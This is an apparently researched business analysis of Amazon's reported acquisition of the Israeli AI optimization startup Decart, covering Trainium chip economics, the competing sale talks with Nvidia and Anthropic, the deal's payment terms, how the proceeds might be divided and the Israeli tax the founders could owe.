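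Getting a model to run well can still take months. Reactor, an AI infrastructure startup, began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it working within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. "Now that we're here, we have the playbook," said co-founder Bryce Schmidtchen, which suggests moving the next model will take less work. But Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

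Whether moving is worthwhile depends mainly on how much a customer spends on chips. Over *T* years, it pays off if:

yearly chip spending × share saved × *T* > one-off cost + extra cost per new model × new models a year × *T*

In an invented example, a company spends $10 million a year on chips and would save 30% with Trainium. Switching costs $2 million, and each of its four new models a year costs an extra $500,000 to tune. Over two years, it would save $6 million on chips but spend the same amount on switching and tuning, so it would have no financial reason to leave Nvidia. Halving the switching cost would leave it $1 million better off, and halving the tuning cost, $2 million.

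With the same costs, a company spending $1 billion a year would save $600 million over two years, so the $6 million cost would hardly matter. A company spending $1 million a year would save only $600,000, so it should not move. Cheaper tuning is therefore most likely to change the decision for companies in between. The largest customers would move anyway, and they want better software to get more work from each chip.

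### Trainium's customers and revenue

Amazon usually reports its chip sales as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. At the start of 2026, Amazon put the combined run rate of Trainium and Graviton above $10 billion. Amazon (2026) reported a run rate of over $20 billion with its first-quarter results, but this also included Nitro, so chip sales had not necessarily doubled. By December the figure was over $25 billion, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). None of these figures shows how much comes from Trainium alone.

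Amazon said in the spring that the chip business was growing by at least 100% a year. At that rate, $20 billion would have become about $30 billion by December. The December figure is a minimum and may have been out of date, so growth may not have slowed.

AWS as a whole had a run rate of $184 billion in the third quarter, about seven times the latest figure for Amazon's chips (Amazon, 2026). Nvidia reported data-centre sales of about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025, roughly twice what Amazon's chips now bring in over a year. Digital Applied's *Amazon May Sell Its AI Chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 80%, with estimates ranging from 75 to 87%.

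Jassy cites a larger figure for Amazon, saying its chip business would bring in about $50 billion a year if it were independent and sold its chips to AWS and others. TechSpot calculates that revenue could reach $100 billion by the time outside sales begin, but it bases this on Jassy's hypothetical figure rather than actual sales.

Customers have also promised to spend far more than they do now. Commitments for Trainium exceeded $225 billion by the first-quarter earnings call, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Anthropic is to get up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI about 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027. In the third quarter, combined commitments for Trainium and Graviton were up more than 20-fold from a year earlier, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

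Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to spring 2026, and over half were Trainium. Nvidia's chips may still provide more of the new computing power, since each one is faster.

Amazon's immediate problem is supply. In April, Amazon said that customers had reserved nearly all of its Trainium3 capacity and a significant part of Trainium4, which was then about 18 months from broad availability. Jassy told investors in October that customers were taking new AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

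Winning more customers from Nvidia would add little to Trainium sales while the chips are sold out, so Decart's technology is worth more to Amazon for getting more output from each chip. That would help immediately, especially in Bedrock, which runs most of its inference on Trainium. If a Bedrock model produces the same number of tokens with 10% fewer chips, Amazon can use the spare chips for other customers.

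### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon has so far only rented out Trainium through its own cloud. According to Digital Applied, Bloomberg reported on 18 June 2026 that the company was in early talks to sell the chips for use in other data centres. Jassy confirmed on the third-quarter earnings call on 29 October that Amazon intended to do so in late 2027 because customers kept asking for it.

Amazon plans to start with complete, ready-to-use systems, according to TechSpot. Engineers under Nafea Bshara and Ron Diamant are testing Trainium in data centres that AWS did not build and with different networking equipment. Peter DeSantis has brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's corporate business, to work out a sales strategy. DeSantis expects the main difficulty to be getting enough chips from TSMC, which makes them.

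Xie and colleagues think Amazon has a strong case because its competitors in chip sales charge very large markups. They expect Amazon's outside sales to include Trainium3. AWS should be putting Trainium4 into service by late 2027, so some outside buyers may get a chip that is no longer Amazon's newest.

Software matters more when Amazon sells Trainium for use in other companies' data centres. In its own data centres, Amazon controls the servers, the network and the Neuron software, and its engineers can investigate when a model runs slowly. A buyer with its own data centre will have to do more of that work itself, perhaps on a network that Trainium's communication code hasn't been tuned for. Reactor needed help from Amazon's employees even on AWS. Amazon could send engineers to a few large buyers but not to hundreds of smaller ones. Nvidia's systems already work in many other companies' data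 centres.

Peddie's main argument for the deal is that it is an attack on Nvidia's advantage among developers. The argument applies more to 2028 than to 2026, but Decart's engineers will need time to learn Amazon's systems, so it makes sense to hire them before the sales begin.

### What Decart could contribute

Decart says DOS already runs on all three main chip families, but it does not seem to have shown one named language model running at full length on all of them. Still, Decart is one of the few teams of its size that have moved demanding models between such different chips, and it knows which parts of that work go wrong.

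Decart's engineers would help most by reducing the tuning work that each new model requires. A new model usually shares most of its operations with older ones, and a few operations take up most of the chip time. If the engineers write fast, flexible Trainium kernels for the most common operations, a customer adopting a new model would only have to tune what is new in it. A good compiler could do some of that tuning automatically.

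Contrary Research makes the more general argument that optimization software like DOS is worth buying as long as it lowers what a customer already pays per token, whereas a model has to compete with the best in the world. This is true, but on Trainium DOS has to beat Amazon's own software, which has improved quickly.

TechSpot describes Decart as a maker of chip compatibility tools and reports that Amazon's deal should make it easier to move models to Trainium. But Decart has mostly marketed DOS for its speed, and TorchNeuron already handles much of the compatibility problem.

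### Reasons to expect less

Anthropic and OpenAI, which buy the most Trainium capacity, need less help with it than Amazon's other customers. They use what TechSpot calls "hard mode", which gives their engineers low-level control of the chip. Diamant expects them to put a lot of effort into "optimizing the last 5% of performance out of the hardware". That effort can pay for itself, since 5% of a billion dollars' worth of computing is $50 million. The labs also know the designs of their unreleased models and may not want to share them with Amazon's staff.

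But Anthropic tried to buy Decart before Amazon did, so it presumably thought the team could improve on its own engineers' work. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that the biggest customers will use ready-made DOS kernels than to doubt the team's value.

Decart's small team would also struggle to keep up with the number of new models. In the roughly three months before its third-quarter results, Amazon added 13 models to Bedrock, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. Decart had about 100 employees in August, some of whom worked on its video models. The team could leave proprietary models to the labs that made them and concentrate on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But these also vary in their attention methods, expert layouts and number formats, and a new chip generation can mean rewriting the kernels for all of them.

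Older cross-chip compilers suffered when they fell behind. TVM often added support for Nvidia's specialised matrix circuits late, and chip makers created their own incompatible versions of it. Lattner blames this partly on the chip makers' conflicting commercial interests. Amazon would have fewer such conflicts because it would own both DOS and Trainium, but its engineers would still be trying to catch up with new models.

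Nvidia is also improving its software and hardware. vLLM and speculative decoding have produced gains on its GPUs, and the Vera Rubin servers that AWS began offering on 1 December have two and a half times the inference performance of the previous generation, according to Haranas's report of Matt Garman's keynote. Customers will compare Trainium with the newest Nvidia systems, so Amazon has to improve just to keep its current price advantage.

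AI agents may reduce the need for specialists on every chip. They helped Amazon develop its two main tools for Trainium and helped Reactor move its model. Chen and Patel also credit them with speeding up Amazon's software work. Agents that can write Trainium kernels help Amazon by making Nvidia's large stock of existing kernels less of an advantage. But they also make the price Amazon is paying for Decart harder to justify, because some of the improvement would have come without the deal.

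Four days after Amazon announced the deal, Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published test results showing excellent inference performance on Trainium without DOS. They wrote that software had been a "humongous challenge" for Trainium but no longer was. If they are right, Amazon has already solved much of the problem that Decart is supposed to help with.

A month earlier, however, Chen and Patel had found Trainium's software "nowhere close" to CUDA's maturity. The two judgments are compatible because Chen and colleagues tested popular inference software on a familiar kind of workload, and Trainium's designers taught them about the chip and helped validate the experiments. An ordinary company with an unusual model won't have that help and is more likely to run into a missing operation or an untuned input size. Decart's work could make the most difference in those cases.

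Decart's technology seems more likely to reduce the cost of running established models on Trainium than to draw researchers away from Nvidia. Researchers with new ideas want code that works the first time, example code from published papers, and colleagues who know the tools. Faster kernels don't directly provide any of these, although more people may write code for Trainium if it becomes widely used to run finished models.

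Amazon also competes with Google. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* describes AWS as a laggard in AI chips that is trying to catch up. Customers who leave CUDA can choose Google's TPUs over Trainium, so easier switching will help Amazon only if Trainium is also attractive compared with TPUs.

### Will DOS keep supporting other chips?

Decart sold DOS as software for any of the main AI chips. Because Decart was independent, a company could license DOS without choosing Nvidia, Google or Amazon, and could use the option of switching chips to bargain for lower prices. Once Amazon owns the software, rival chipmakers and their customers will have reason to wonder whether Amazon will give other chips the same attention as Trainium.

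Amazon has made no public promise about this. According to Anadolu Ajansı, its announcement emphasised custom chips and inference for Amazon's customers. Those aims are compatible with supporting Nvidia chips but give Amazon little reason to keep improving DOS for TPUs.

Amazon has a strong interest in keeping DOS working on Nvidia GPUs for its own use. The 2 million GPUs it plans to add over two years would cost $106 billion at $53,000 each. Getting 5% more work out of them would be worth about $5.3 billion, around 70% of the deal's reported price. That is the most a 5% gain could bring Amazon, because many customers rent GPUs and run their own software on them. In Bedrock, Amazon could use DOS directly and either keep the savings or lower its prices.

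Amazon also needs a good relationship with Nvidia, which supplies those GPUs and signed a new agreement with AWS this autumn. Openly neglecting Nvidia's chips would annoy the many customers who want to keep using them. But Amazon has less reason to make Nvidia's GPUs cheaper to use for everyone who rents them, because that would reduce the advantage of switching to Trainium.

DOS's support for TPUs is the least likely to continue. Amazon is not known to run any TPUs, and Google competes with it in both cloud computing and chips. Decart's engineers might still apply what they learned on TPUs to Trainium, which also emphasizes large matrix engines and software-managed memory.

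The future of Decart's existing licensees, which it has not named, is also unclear. If some compete with AWS, Amazon would be helping them lower their costs every time it improved their version of DOS. Contracts may require Amazon to support them for a while, but offering rivals its best new work would make little business sense unless they paid a great deal for it. Amazon is more likely to let such licences run out.

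Google's XLA compiler is a useful precedent. Google published a version for other chips and announced in 2023 that the project would become independent, but it kept control of the project and kept its best TPU compiler private. Lattner says he never saw Google prioritize a change that helped other chips if it risked TPU performance. Google's engineers were paid to make TPUs fast, so the other versions could lag without anyone sabotaging them. Decart's engineers will have similar incentives at Annapurna Labs.

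Amazon has continued to add competitors' AI models to Bedrock, although *AWS re:Invent 2025* (Ashley, Montenegro and colleagues, 2025) described AWS as moving from a neutral host to a company that makes its own models and chips. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years. Amazon can be neutral about models because it earns money whichever one a customer picks, and more if the model runs on Trainium. It has no such reason to be neutral about chips in other companies' data centres.

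### Modular, OctoAI and Run:ai

Other chip makers have bought similar companies. The closest comparison is Modular, Lattner's company, whose software runs AI models on chips from several makers. Investors valued it at $1.6 billion in September 2025, and Qualcomm agreed to buy it for two and a half times that, $4 billion, in June 2026, according to Contrary Research. Amazon's reported price is a little under twice Decart's May valuation.

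Qualcomm has more reason than Amazon to keep the software it bought working on other companies' chips. It is a much smaller supplier of AI chips for data centres, so few developers would adopt software that worked only on its hardware. If they use Modular's software on Nvidia's GPUs, they can later try Qualcomm's chips with less effort. Amazon already has large customers for Trainium and can improve DOS for them without winning over the rest of the industry. Even so, Lattner's criticism of Google's control over XLA now applies to his own company, because Qualcomm will decide which chips Modular's engineers work on first.

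Nvidia bought OctoAI, a company founded by TVM's core contributors, in late 2024. TVM remained open source, but Nvidia gained many of the people who knew it best. Amazon's deal could have the same effect on DOS even if every existing licence stays in force, because engineers have to keep updating such software for new chips and models.

Run:ai, an Israeli company that Nvidia agreed to buy in April 2024, is a looser comparison. Its software shares a company's GPUs among teams and jobs so that fewer sit idle, whereas DOS makes each job run faster. Nvidia later released Run:ai's scheduler as open source, at little risk because most of the chips that customers wanted to schedule were Nvidia's. Amazon could publish Decart's best Trainium kernels with similarly little risk, since they are of little use without Trainium, but publishing Decart's GPU work would help every cloud company that competes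 with AWS.

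## The sale talks with Nvidia, Anthropic and Amazon

On 10 August 2026, 15 weeks before Amazon announced its agreement, newspapers first reported that Decart was for sale. Neither Decart nor any of the reported buyers seems to have confirmed the talks in those weeks. The reported prices and the accounts of who turned down whom come from unnamed people, some of whom probably wanted Decart to look sought after. Elon Musk's denial was the only public statement from a supposed bidder.

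### The first reports

Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026) reported on 10 August that Decart had begun negotiating a sale after receiving offers of about $5 billion, one of them believed to be from Nvidia. Neither company responded. People in the market who knew Decart doubted that anyone intended to buy it, because its sales were low and it had changed its product focus. They thought its engineers were more likely to attract a buyer than its products.

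Calcalist gave a different account the same day in *Israeli AI startup Decart nearing $6 billion sale, Musk’s SpaceX circling*. It put the price at $6 billion to $7 billion and said the parties could sign within a week. It also reported that Nvidia had almost reached an agreement with Decart when another large international company made an approach, which the founders decided to pursue instead. Calcalist did not name the new bidder, and Decart declined to comment.

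### Anthropic's offer

Two days later, Doan and colleagues reported in Bloomberg that Anthropic was in talks to buy Decart for about $6 billion, and that Decart's team would join Anthropic's inference and performance organization. One of their sources said Decart's software could help Anthropic serve more users with the computers it already had. Reuters then reported the talks from its own source but relied on Bloomberg for the price, in a story DealStreetAsia ran as *Anthropic in talks to buy Nvidia-backed Decart AI*. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg or Reuters.

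At $6 billion, Decart would have been Anthropic's largest known acquisition. The largest until then had cost $400 million, for a team of fewer than ten people, according to Colliander (2026), in *Anthropic hoppar av miljardaffären med startup*. That was more than $40 million per person, compared with about $60 million for each of Decart's roughly 100 employees, so the two deals were much closer in price per person than in total price.

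On 16 August, Calcalist journalists Hazani and Shulman (2026) reported a higher price of about $7 billion in *לקראת חתימת הסכם*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet. They said the companies were exchanging drafts. Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal* added that Anthropic would pay mostly in its own shares and could sign in September, before its expected stock market listing. Decart had hired Catalyst, a small investment bank, to advise it.

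It is unclear whether Anthropic raised its offer. The Jewish Press' *Israeli AI Startup Decart Nears $7 Billion Sale to Anthropic* (2026) said the offer had risen within days, but it was summarising other outlets. Globes still expected a price of $6 billion on 16 August, and Bloomberg used that figure again when the talks ended. The $6 billion and $7 billion figures may come from different sources, or from different ways of valuing the same number of Anthropic shares.

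Anthropic's shares were a large part of the deal's appeal. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli AI startup Decart nears multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* reported that Decart's shareholders believed they could earn a higher return from Anthropic stock, with the company preparing to list at a valuation of $2 trillion. Calcalist also reported that the founders and Sequoia, Decart's largest investor, thought Anthropic was the best company to develop the business further. Anthropic had no development centre in Israel, so Decart would have become its first.

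### Anthropic's withdrawal

Bloomberg reported on 7 September that Anthropic had decided not to buy Decart. Anthropic had already carried out due diligence, a buyer's examination of a company's accounts, contracts and technology before a purchase. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Anthropic decides not to pursue acquisition of Decart AI*. Both companies declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has walked away from its $6bn Decart deal, Bloomberg reports*.

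Anthropic and Decart might still work together, Bloomberg's sources said. Anthropic could become a customer of Decart or invest in it, according to Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026). If Anthropic was seriously considering either, it probably still thought the technology was useful but had decided against owning the company, or against paying $6 billion for it.

Bloomberg gave no reason for the withdrawal, and Colliander pointed out that its report did not show whether Anthropic objected to the price or to something it found during due diligence. When Amazon signed in November, i24NEWS still described the reasons as not publicly established.

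In *בחרו באנתרופיק*, an analysis in Globes' Hebrew edition, Gilead (2026) collected several guesses from people in the industry. One was that Anthropic had demanded that Decart move its operations to San Francisco. If so, the demand would have been a serious obstacle, since about five in six of Decart's employees were in Israel, and it would have ended hopes of an Israeli development centre.

Another guess was that Anthropic withdrew because of its coming listing. Colliander suggested that a company about to go public wants to show investors both low costs and restraint in making acquisitions, and that buying Decart would have helped only with costs. In August, however, commentators had used the listing to explain why Anthropic wanted the deal. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn*, thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence, because Decart's software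 could help Anthropic control its costs before investors saw its accounts. The listing could have influenced Anthropic either way, so it is weak evidence of why the company withdrew.

### How the talks with Nvidia ended

After losing Anthropic, Decart tried to revive its talks with Nvidia, but Nvidia declined, according to i24NEWS. The report gives neither a date nor a reason. On 8 September, Globes had cited doubts in the market that Nvidia could make another purchase of that size, because it had just completed its $12.9 billion acquisition of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nvidia could certainly have afforded it, since $7 billion is less than two weeks of its data-centre sales at the late-2025 rate. It may have been too busy with Hugging Face, or lost interest after Decart chose someone else.

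Accounts contradict each other about how the first round of talks ended. One comes from Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026), an article on an investor news feed.

| Source | Date | How the talks ended | What that implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcalist | 10 August | They collapsed "after higher offers emerged" | Nvidia was outbid |
| Simply Wall St | 14 August | Nvidia "exited" | Nvidia may have withdrawn |
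| Calcalist | Mid-August | Decart halted them after Anthropic's offer, although Nvidia had probably offered more | Decart turned down a higher price |
| Globes | 8 September | The founders rejected a higher offer from Nvidia because they preferred Anthropic shares | Decart turned down a higher price |

The claim that Nvidia withdrew has the least support. Simply Wall St, which publishes stock commentary, cites no source of its own for it and may have used "exited" loosely to describe talks that someone else ended. Calcalist and Globes agree that Decart left Nvidia for Anthropic. Both later reported that Nvidia had offered more than Anthropic, although Calcalist presented this as a belief and neither gave a figure. Nvidia's offer would have been above $6 billion or above $7 billion, depending on which version of Anthropic's offer is correct.

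Calcalist's two accounts are compatible if the founders expected Anthropic's shares to rise, because Anthropic's offer could then have been lower on paper but worth more to them. Nvidia might also have raised its bid after Anthropic entered the talks, but no one has reported that.

Calcalist suggested that Nvidia could offer more partly because it already owned shares in Decart. Its stake of about 2.5% can explain only a small difference, since Nvidia would have received back about $175 million of a $7 billion price.

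### SpaceX, Nebius and Google

Most reports of other bidders seem to originate with Calcalist. On 10 August it reported that "several high-tech sources speculated" that the unnamed company was SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. It also named Amazon and the cloud company Nebius as interested "according to estimates", without saying whose.

There was some reason to suspect SpaceX. Musk had posted "wow" after trying Oasis in 2024 and had stayed in regular contact with Dean Leitersdorf, according to Calcalist. Shaun Maguire, the Sequoia partner who had backed Decart since its $21 million round, was also close to Musk. These connections would have made an approach easy, but they don't show that one took place.

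Musk called the report "fake news" on X. Calcalist's *Anthropic in talks to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart for $6 billion* responded on 13 August that sources involved in Decart's negotiations had insisted SpaceX was interested, a much stronger claim than the speculation Calcalist had reported three days earlier. SpaceX may have made enquiries without bidding, in which case both sides could believe they were telling the truth. Calcalist later said SpaceX had considered buying Decart and might return.

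In mid-August, Calcalist wrote that news of the sale might have led other companies, including Google, to look at Decart. The newspaper did not report an offer. Its main evidence for Google's interest was that Google had agreed to buy another Israeli company, Wiz, for $32 billion. There is even less information about Nebius.

On 14 August, Simply Wall St described an auction in which Amazon was considering a bid and SpaceX and Nebius were interested. The article gave the same price range as Calcalist, $6 billion to $7 billion, and probably drew on Calcalist's report, directly or through another outlet. If so, the August evidence of Amazon's interest was no stronger than the evidence of Nebius's, even though Amazon later became the buyer.

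### Amazon's negotiations

On 11 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart for about $7 billion. Amazon and Decart did not comment, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026). An undated video caption on i24NEWS's website gives $5.5 billion as the price of a possible sale to Amazon after Anthropic withdrew. The lower figure may reflect an earlier stage of the talks, or it may be wrong.

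On 19 November, Globes reported that Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna Labs, was leading the talks for Amazon, which expected to pay more than $7 billion. It predicted that the two sides would finish before Thanksgiving, on 26 November, and that Amazon would present the deal at re:Invent, which began on 30 November. They signed the agreement overnight between 22 and 23 November, and Amazon announced it on 23 November. Neither company had publicly confirmed a sale before then.

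Globes called the negotiations "protracted" without saying when they began. They lasted at least six weeks, counting from the Wall Street Journal's report to the signing. If Amazon started serious talks only after Anthropic withdrew, they lasted at most 11 weeks, so about two months is a reasonable estimate. But Amazon may have been talking to Decart in August, as Calcalist suspected, and the two companies already had a commercial partnership.

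Bshara's team had worked with Decart for over a year, while Anthropic, as far as anyone has reported, had only a few weeks of due diligence. Amazon was therefore better placed to judge what it was buying. But Bshara had publicly praised Decart's work, and a successful purchase would benefit his own division, so he could have been willing to pay too much despite being well informed. It is not known who else at Amazon reviewed the price.

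### Why Amazon's price was higher than Anthropic's

Amazon's reported price of $7.5 billion is 25% more than the $6 billion that Bloomberg reported for Anthropic, but only 7% more than the $7 billion that Calcalist reported. Any increase is still surprising, because Decart had lost one buyer after due diligence and failed to win back another, and Gilead warned in September that the company might struggle to find a third.

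The two prices are not directly comparable.

| | Anthropic's proposed deal | Amazon's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price | $6 billion or $7 billion | About $7.5 billion |
| Payment | Mostly or entirely in Anthropic shares | Cash and Amazon shares, according to most reports |
| Conditions | Not reported | Partly dependent on targets over five years |
| What the buyer gets | The company | The optimization technology and the team |

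The value of Anthropic's offer depended on how the two sides priced its shares. Dina reported that Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at about $965 billion. If Decart's owners had received $6 billion of shares at that valuation, and Anthropic had then listed at $2 trillion, their shares would have been worth about $12.4 billion, ignoring any new shares Anthropic issued. If the agreement had already valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, the owners would have gained nothing from a listing at that level. Nobody has reported which valuation the parties used. Amazon's shares are easier to value and sell, but few investors would expect them to double in a few months.

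Amazon's offer is worth less than the headline $7.5 billion because the payment has conditions. If a fifth of it depended on targets that Decart's team missed, Amazon would pay $6 billion, the same as Anthropic's reported price. Anthropic might have imposed similar conditions, since buyers of small teams usually want the founders to stay, but the reports do not mention any.

Amazon is also getting less of the company, which should have lowered the price, though probably not by much, because neither buyer seems to have wanted Decart mainly for its world models. Anthropic, like Amazon, wanted the optimization software, according to Colliander and The Next Web. Buying selected assets could even have made Decart more attractive to Amazon, which may have been able to avoid any problem Anthropic found in the video business or the company's contracts. There is no evidence that Anthropic found such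 a problem, however, and a weakness in the optimization software would have mattered to both buyers.

If the price really was higher, the simplest explanation is that the software is worth more to Amazon. Amazon can use it to improve chips that it rents and plans to sell to many customers, while Anthropic would have used it mainly to run its own models. Anthropic also rents Trainium capacity from Amazon, so it may get some of the benefit without buying Decart.

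That explains why Amazon could afford to pay more than Anthropic, but not why it had to. A buyer with no competition would normally try to pay only slightly more than the owners could get by keeping the company. Decart did not urgently need cash, so its owners could have refused a low offer. Amazon may also have feared that Google or Nvidia would bid if the talks dragged on. It is not known whether either company made a bid in the autumn.

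## The price, the payment terms and who receives the money

The Financial Times and The Information reported a price of about $7.5 billion two days before Amazon announced the deal, according to *Amazon Nears $7.5 Billion Deal for AI Startup Decart* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of press reports. Dina traces the same figure to one person who spoke to Bloomberg, while Globes put the price at more than $7.5 billion. All these reports seem to rely on unnamed people, possibly the same ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

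Calcalist gave a more detailed account, which Faisal also summarises. Amazon would pay more than $7 billion in cash, shares and deferred payments, and earnouts could bring the total to nearly $7.5 billion. Sellers receive earnouts only if the business meets agreed targets after the sale. If Calcalist is right, less than $500 million of the price depends on performance.

### Cash or shares?

Reports of the form of payment conflict, and Globes has described it in several ways.

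| Date | Source | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Globes | Cash and stock, with incentives for meeting targets |
| By 22 November | Calcalist | Cash, stock and deferred payments, plus earnouts |
| 23 November | Globes | Shares, but with a tax estimate that assumes cash |
| 25 November | Globes | Stages over five years, with no mention of cash or shares |

The payment is most likely a mixture of cash and Amazon shares, although the last of these reports, Globes' *Israel Tax Authority demands NIS 12b more from Wiz founders* (2026), does not settle the question. Two newspapers reported a mixture, and Globes' article of 23 November discusses what would happen if the founders chose to take part of their money in Amazon shares, which implies that they could also take cash.

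Amazon has a reason to prefer paying in shares. Its free cash flow over the 12 months to September was minus $42.4 billion, and investors were worried about how fast it was spending, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). But it could afford to pay in cash, since $7.5 billion is about 12 days of its planned capital spending for 2026.

Being paid in shares would expose the founders to changes in Amazon's stock price, which fell 7% in after-hours trading when the company published its third-quarter results. If the agreement sets a number of shares, a fall of that size would reduce a $4.8 billion payment by about $340 million. If it sets a dollar amount, Amazon would have to give them more shares after a fall.

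### Five years of conditions

The three founders have promised to stay at Amazon for five years, according to Globes, which calls that exceptionally long for an acquisition. Globes also reports that they will receive most of their money in the later years. Calcalist reported that they also agreed not to start a competing business. Buyers usually assume that founders like these will leave once their commitment ends, so Amazon has paid to delay their departure. Amazon has released a new generation of Trainium roughly every two years, and at that pace the founders would stay for Trainium4 and at least one successor.

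It is less clear how much of the payment depends on the targets. On 19 November, Globes described performance incentives as one part of the payment, much as Calcalist did. Four days later, Globes described the whole deal as contingent on targets. The earlier description is more plausible, because Decart's outside investors would be unlikely to accept a deal in which all their money depended on what Amazon's managers and Decart's former employees did over the next five years.

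Nobody has reported what the targets are. They might concern the speed of certain models on Trainium, but it would be hard to separate Decart's contribution from that of the engineers who already work on the chip. The founders would also depend on Amazon for the staff and projects they need to meet the targets.

The delay itself makes the money worth less. Suppose Amazon pays the founders on a hypothetical schedule of 10% after each of the first two years, 20% after the third and 30% after each of the last two. If they could earn 10% a year by investing elsewhere, $4.8 billion paid on that schedule would be worth about $3.4 billion today. A fixed number of Amazon shares would be worth more than that if the share price rose before the founders received them.

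### How founders, staff and investors might divide the money

If everyone receives money in proportion to their shares, the division is simple:

- founders: 64% × $7.5 billion = $4.8 billion;
- employees: 6% × $7.5 billion = $450 million;
- investors: 30% × $7.5 billion = $2.25 billion.

The first two figures match those in Globes, which says that founders and employees together hold about 70%. Its average of $1.5 billion per founder is a little low, since a third of $4.8 billion is $1.6 billion. Globes does not say how much each of the three founders holds.

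About 100 employees will share the $450 million, according to גלעד (2026) in Globes' Hebrew edition (*אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים*), so the English edition's reference to hundreds of employees was probably loose wording. The average is about $4.5 million each before tax, but early employees usually hold far more shares than recent ones. The staff include Yossi Sariel, who joined Decart's management this year, according to שחף and ליאור (2026) (*וואו" של מאסק ו-7.5 מיליארד מאמזון*).

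Investors as a group would receive nearly five times the $456 million they put in. The first investors would receive a much higher multiple than later ones because they paid much less for their shares. The next table estimates what each round's investors would receive, assuming that the reported valuations include the new money and that each later round reduced everyone's percentage equally.

| Round | Invested | Estimated stake now | Share of $7.5 billion | Multiple |
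|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $21 million | 17% | $1.3 billion | 60 |
| December 2024 | $32 million | 5.7% | $430 million | 13 |
| August 2025 | $100 million | 3.0% | $220 million | 2.2 |
| May 2026 | $300 million | 7.5% | $560 million | 1.9 |

These stakes add up to about 33%, not counting the stake bought with the first $3 million Decart raised. The investors may therefore own somewhat more than 30%, and the founders somewhat less than the estimated 64%. If the valuations exclude the new money, the four stakes add up to about 29%, which leaves very little of the 30% for the first investor. Each percentage point is worth $75 million.

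Nvidia would receive about $190 million, nearly twice what it paid. Aleph, an Israeli venture fund, has a very small stake. Most of the other large investors are American.

### Why the actual split may differ

Startup investors usually have a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. In the most common version, each investor chooses between a refund and a share of the proceeds. The May 2026 investors would choose the share, because 7.5% of $7.5 billion is well above the $300 million they paid. They would prefer the refund only if shareholders had less than $4 billion to divide.

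Some investors negotiate better terms that give them both a refund of their investment and a share of the remaining money. Decart's terms are not public, but if all of its investors had that right, they would first take $456 million and then 30% of the remaining $7.04 billion, for a total of about $2.57 billion. The founders would receive about $4.5 billion instead of $4.8 billion.

Retention pay could have a larger effect. If $1.5 billion of the price were pay for the founders and engineers over the next five years, only $6 billion would be left for shareholders, and the investors' 30% would be worth $1.8 billion instead of $2.25 billion. The founders therefore have an interest in classifying more of the money as pay, at the investors' expense.

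When Google bought the cybersecurity company Wiz, it set aside about $1.5 billion in bonuses for employees who stayed, in addition to what they received for their shares, according to Ynetnews' *Google’s $32B Wiz acquisition to close this week*. Reports on the Decart deal do not separate retention bonuses from payment for shares. The founders must stay to collect the full amount, which suggests that at least some of their $4.8 billion is pay for future work.

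The payment for the technology would normally go to Decart, which would have to settle its debts and taxes before distributing the rest to shareholders.

### The Israeli tax bill

Globes estimates that the founders could owe up to NIS 5.5 billion in Israeli tax. It applies a maximum capital gains rate of 30% and a surtax of up to 5%, and assumes that Amazon pays entirely in cash:

35% × $4.8 billion = $1.68 billion

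That equals NIS 5.5 billion at about 3.27 shekels to the dollar. At the rate of about 3 shekels that Globes used in August, the bill would be about NIS 5 billion. שחף and ליאור put the state's possible revenue at about NIS 6 billion. Their figure might include tax on the employees' shares, which would add about half a billion shekels at the same rates. Most of the investors are foreign and do not owe this tax.

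The 30% rate applies to shareholders who own at least 10% of a company, while others pay 25%. Wiz's founders, who held about 10% each, are due to pay 25% plus the surtax, according to Globes. Decart's founders probably don't qualify for the lower rate, because their average stake is 21%. If they did, they would owe $1.44 billion, including the surtax.

Payment in shares can postpone the tax. Racheli Guz-Lavi, a tax lawyer whom Globes interviewed when Anthropic was the expected buyer, said that shares are normally taxed when received, even if the owner cannot yet sell them. If the deal meets certain legal conditions, however, the owner can wait to pay until selling the shares, and the tax then depends on their value at the sale. On shares originally worth $1.6 billion, a founder would owe $560 million if the price stayed the same, $840 million if it rose by half before the sale, and $280 million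 if it fell by half.

The five-year condition could increase the tax owed. If the tax authority decided that part of the money was pay for future work, it could tax that part as wages, at up to about 50%.

Globes also assumed in its calculation that the founders were selling their shares. If Decart's American parent company sells the technology instead, it may owe corporate tax before the shareholders receive anything. At the US federal rate of 21%, the tax on a $7.5 billion sale could reach almost $1.6 billion, and the founders' 64% would then be worth about $3.8 billion before their own tax. Decart and Amazon may have found a structure that avoids the corporate tax. Calcalist reported that changes to the legal structure delayed the talks in the final weeks, but did not say what the changes were.

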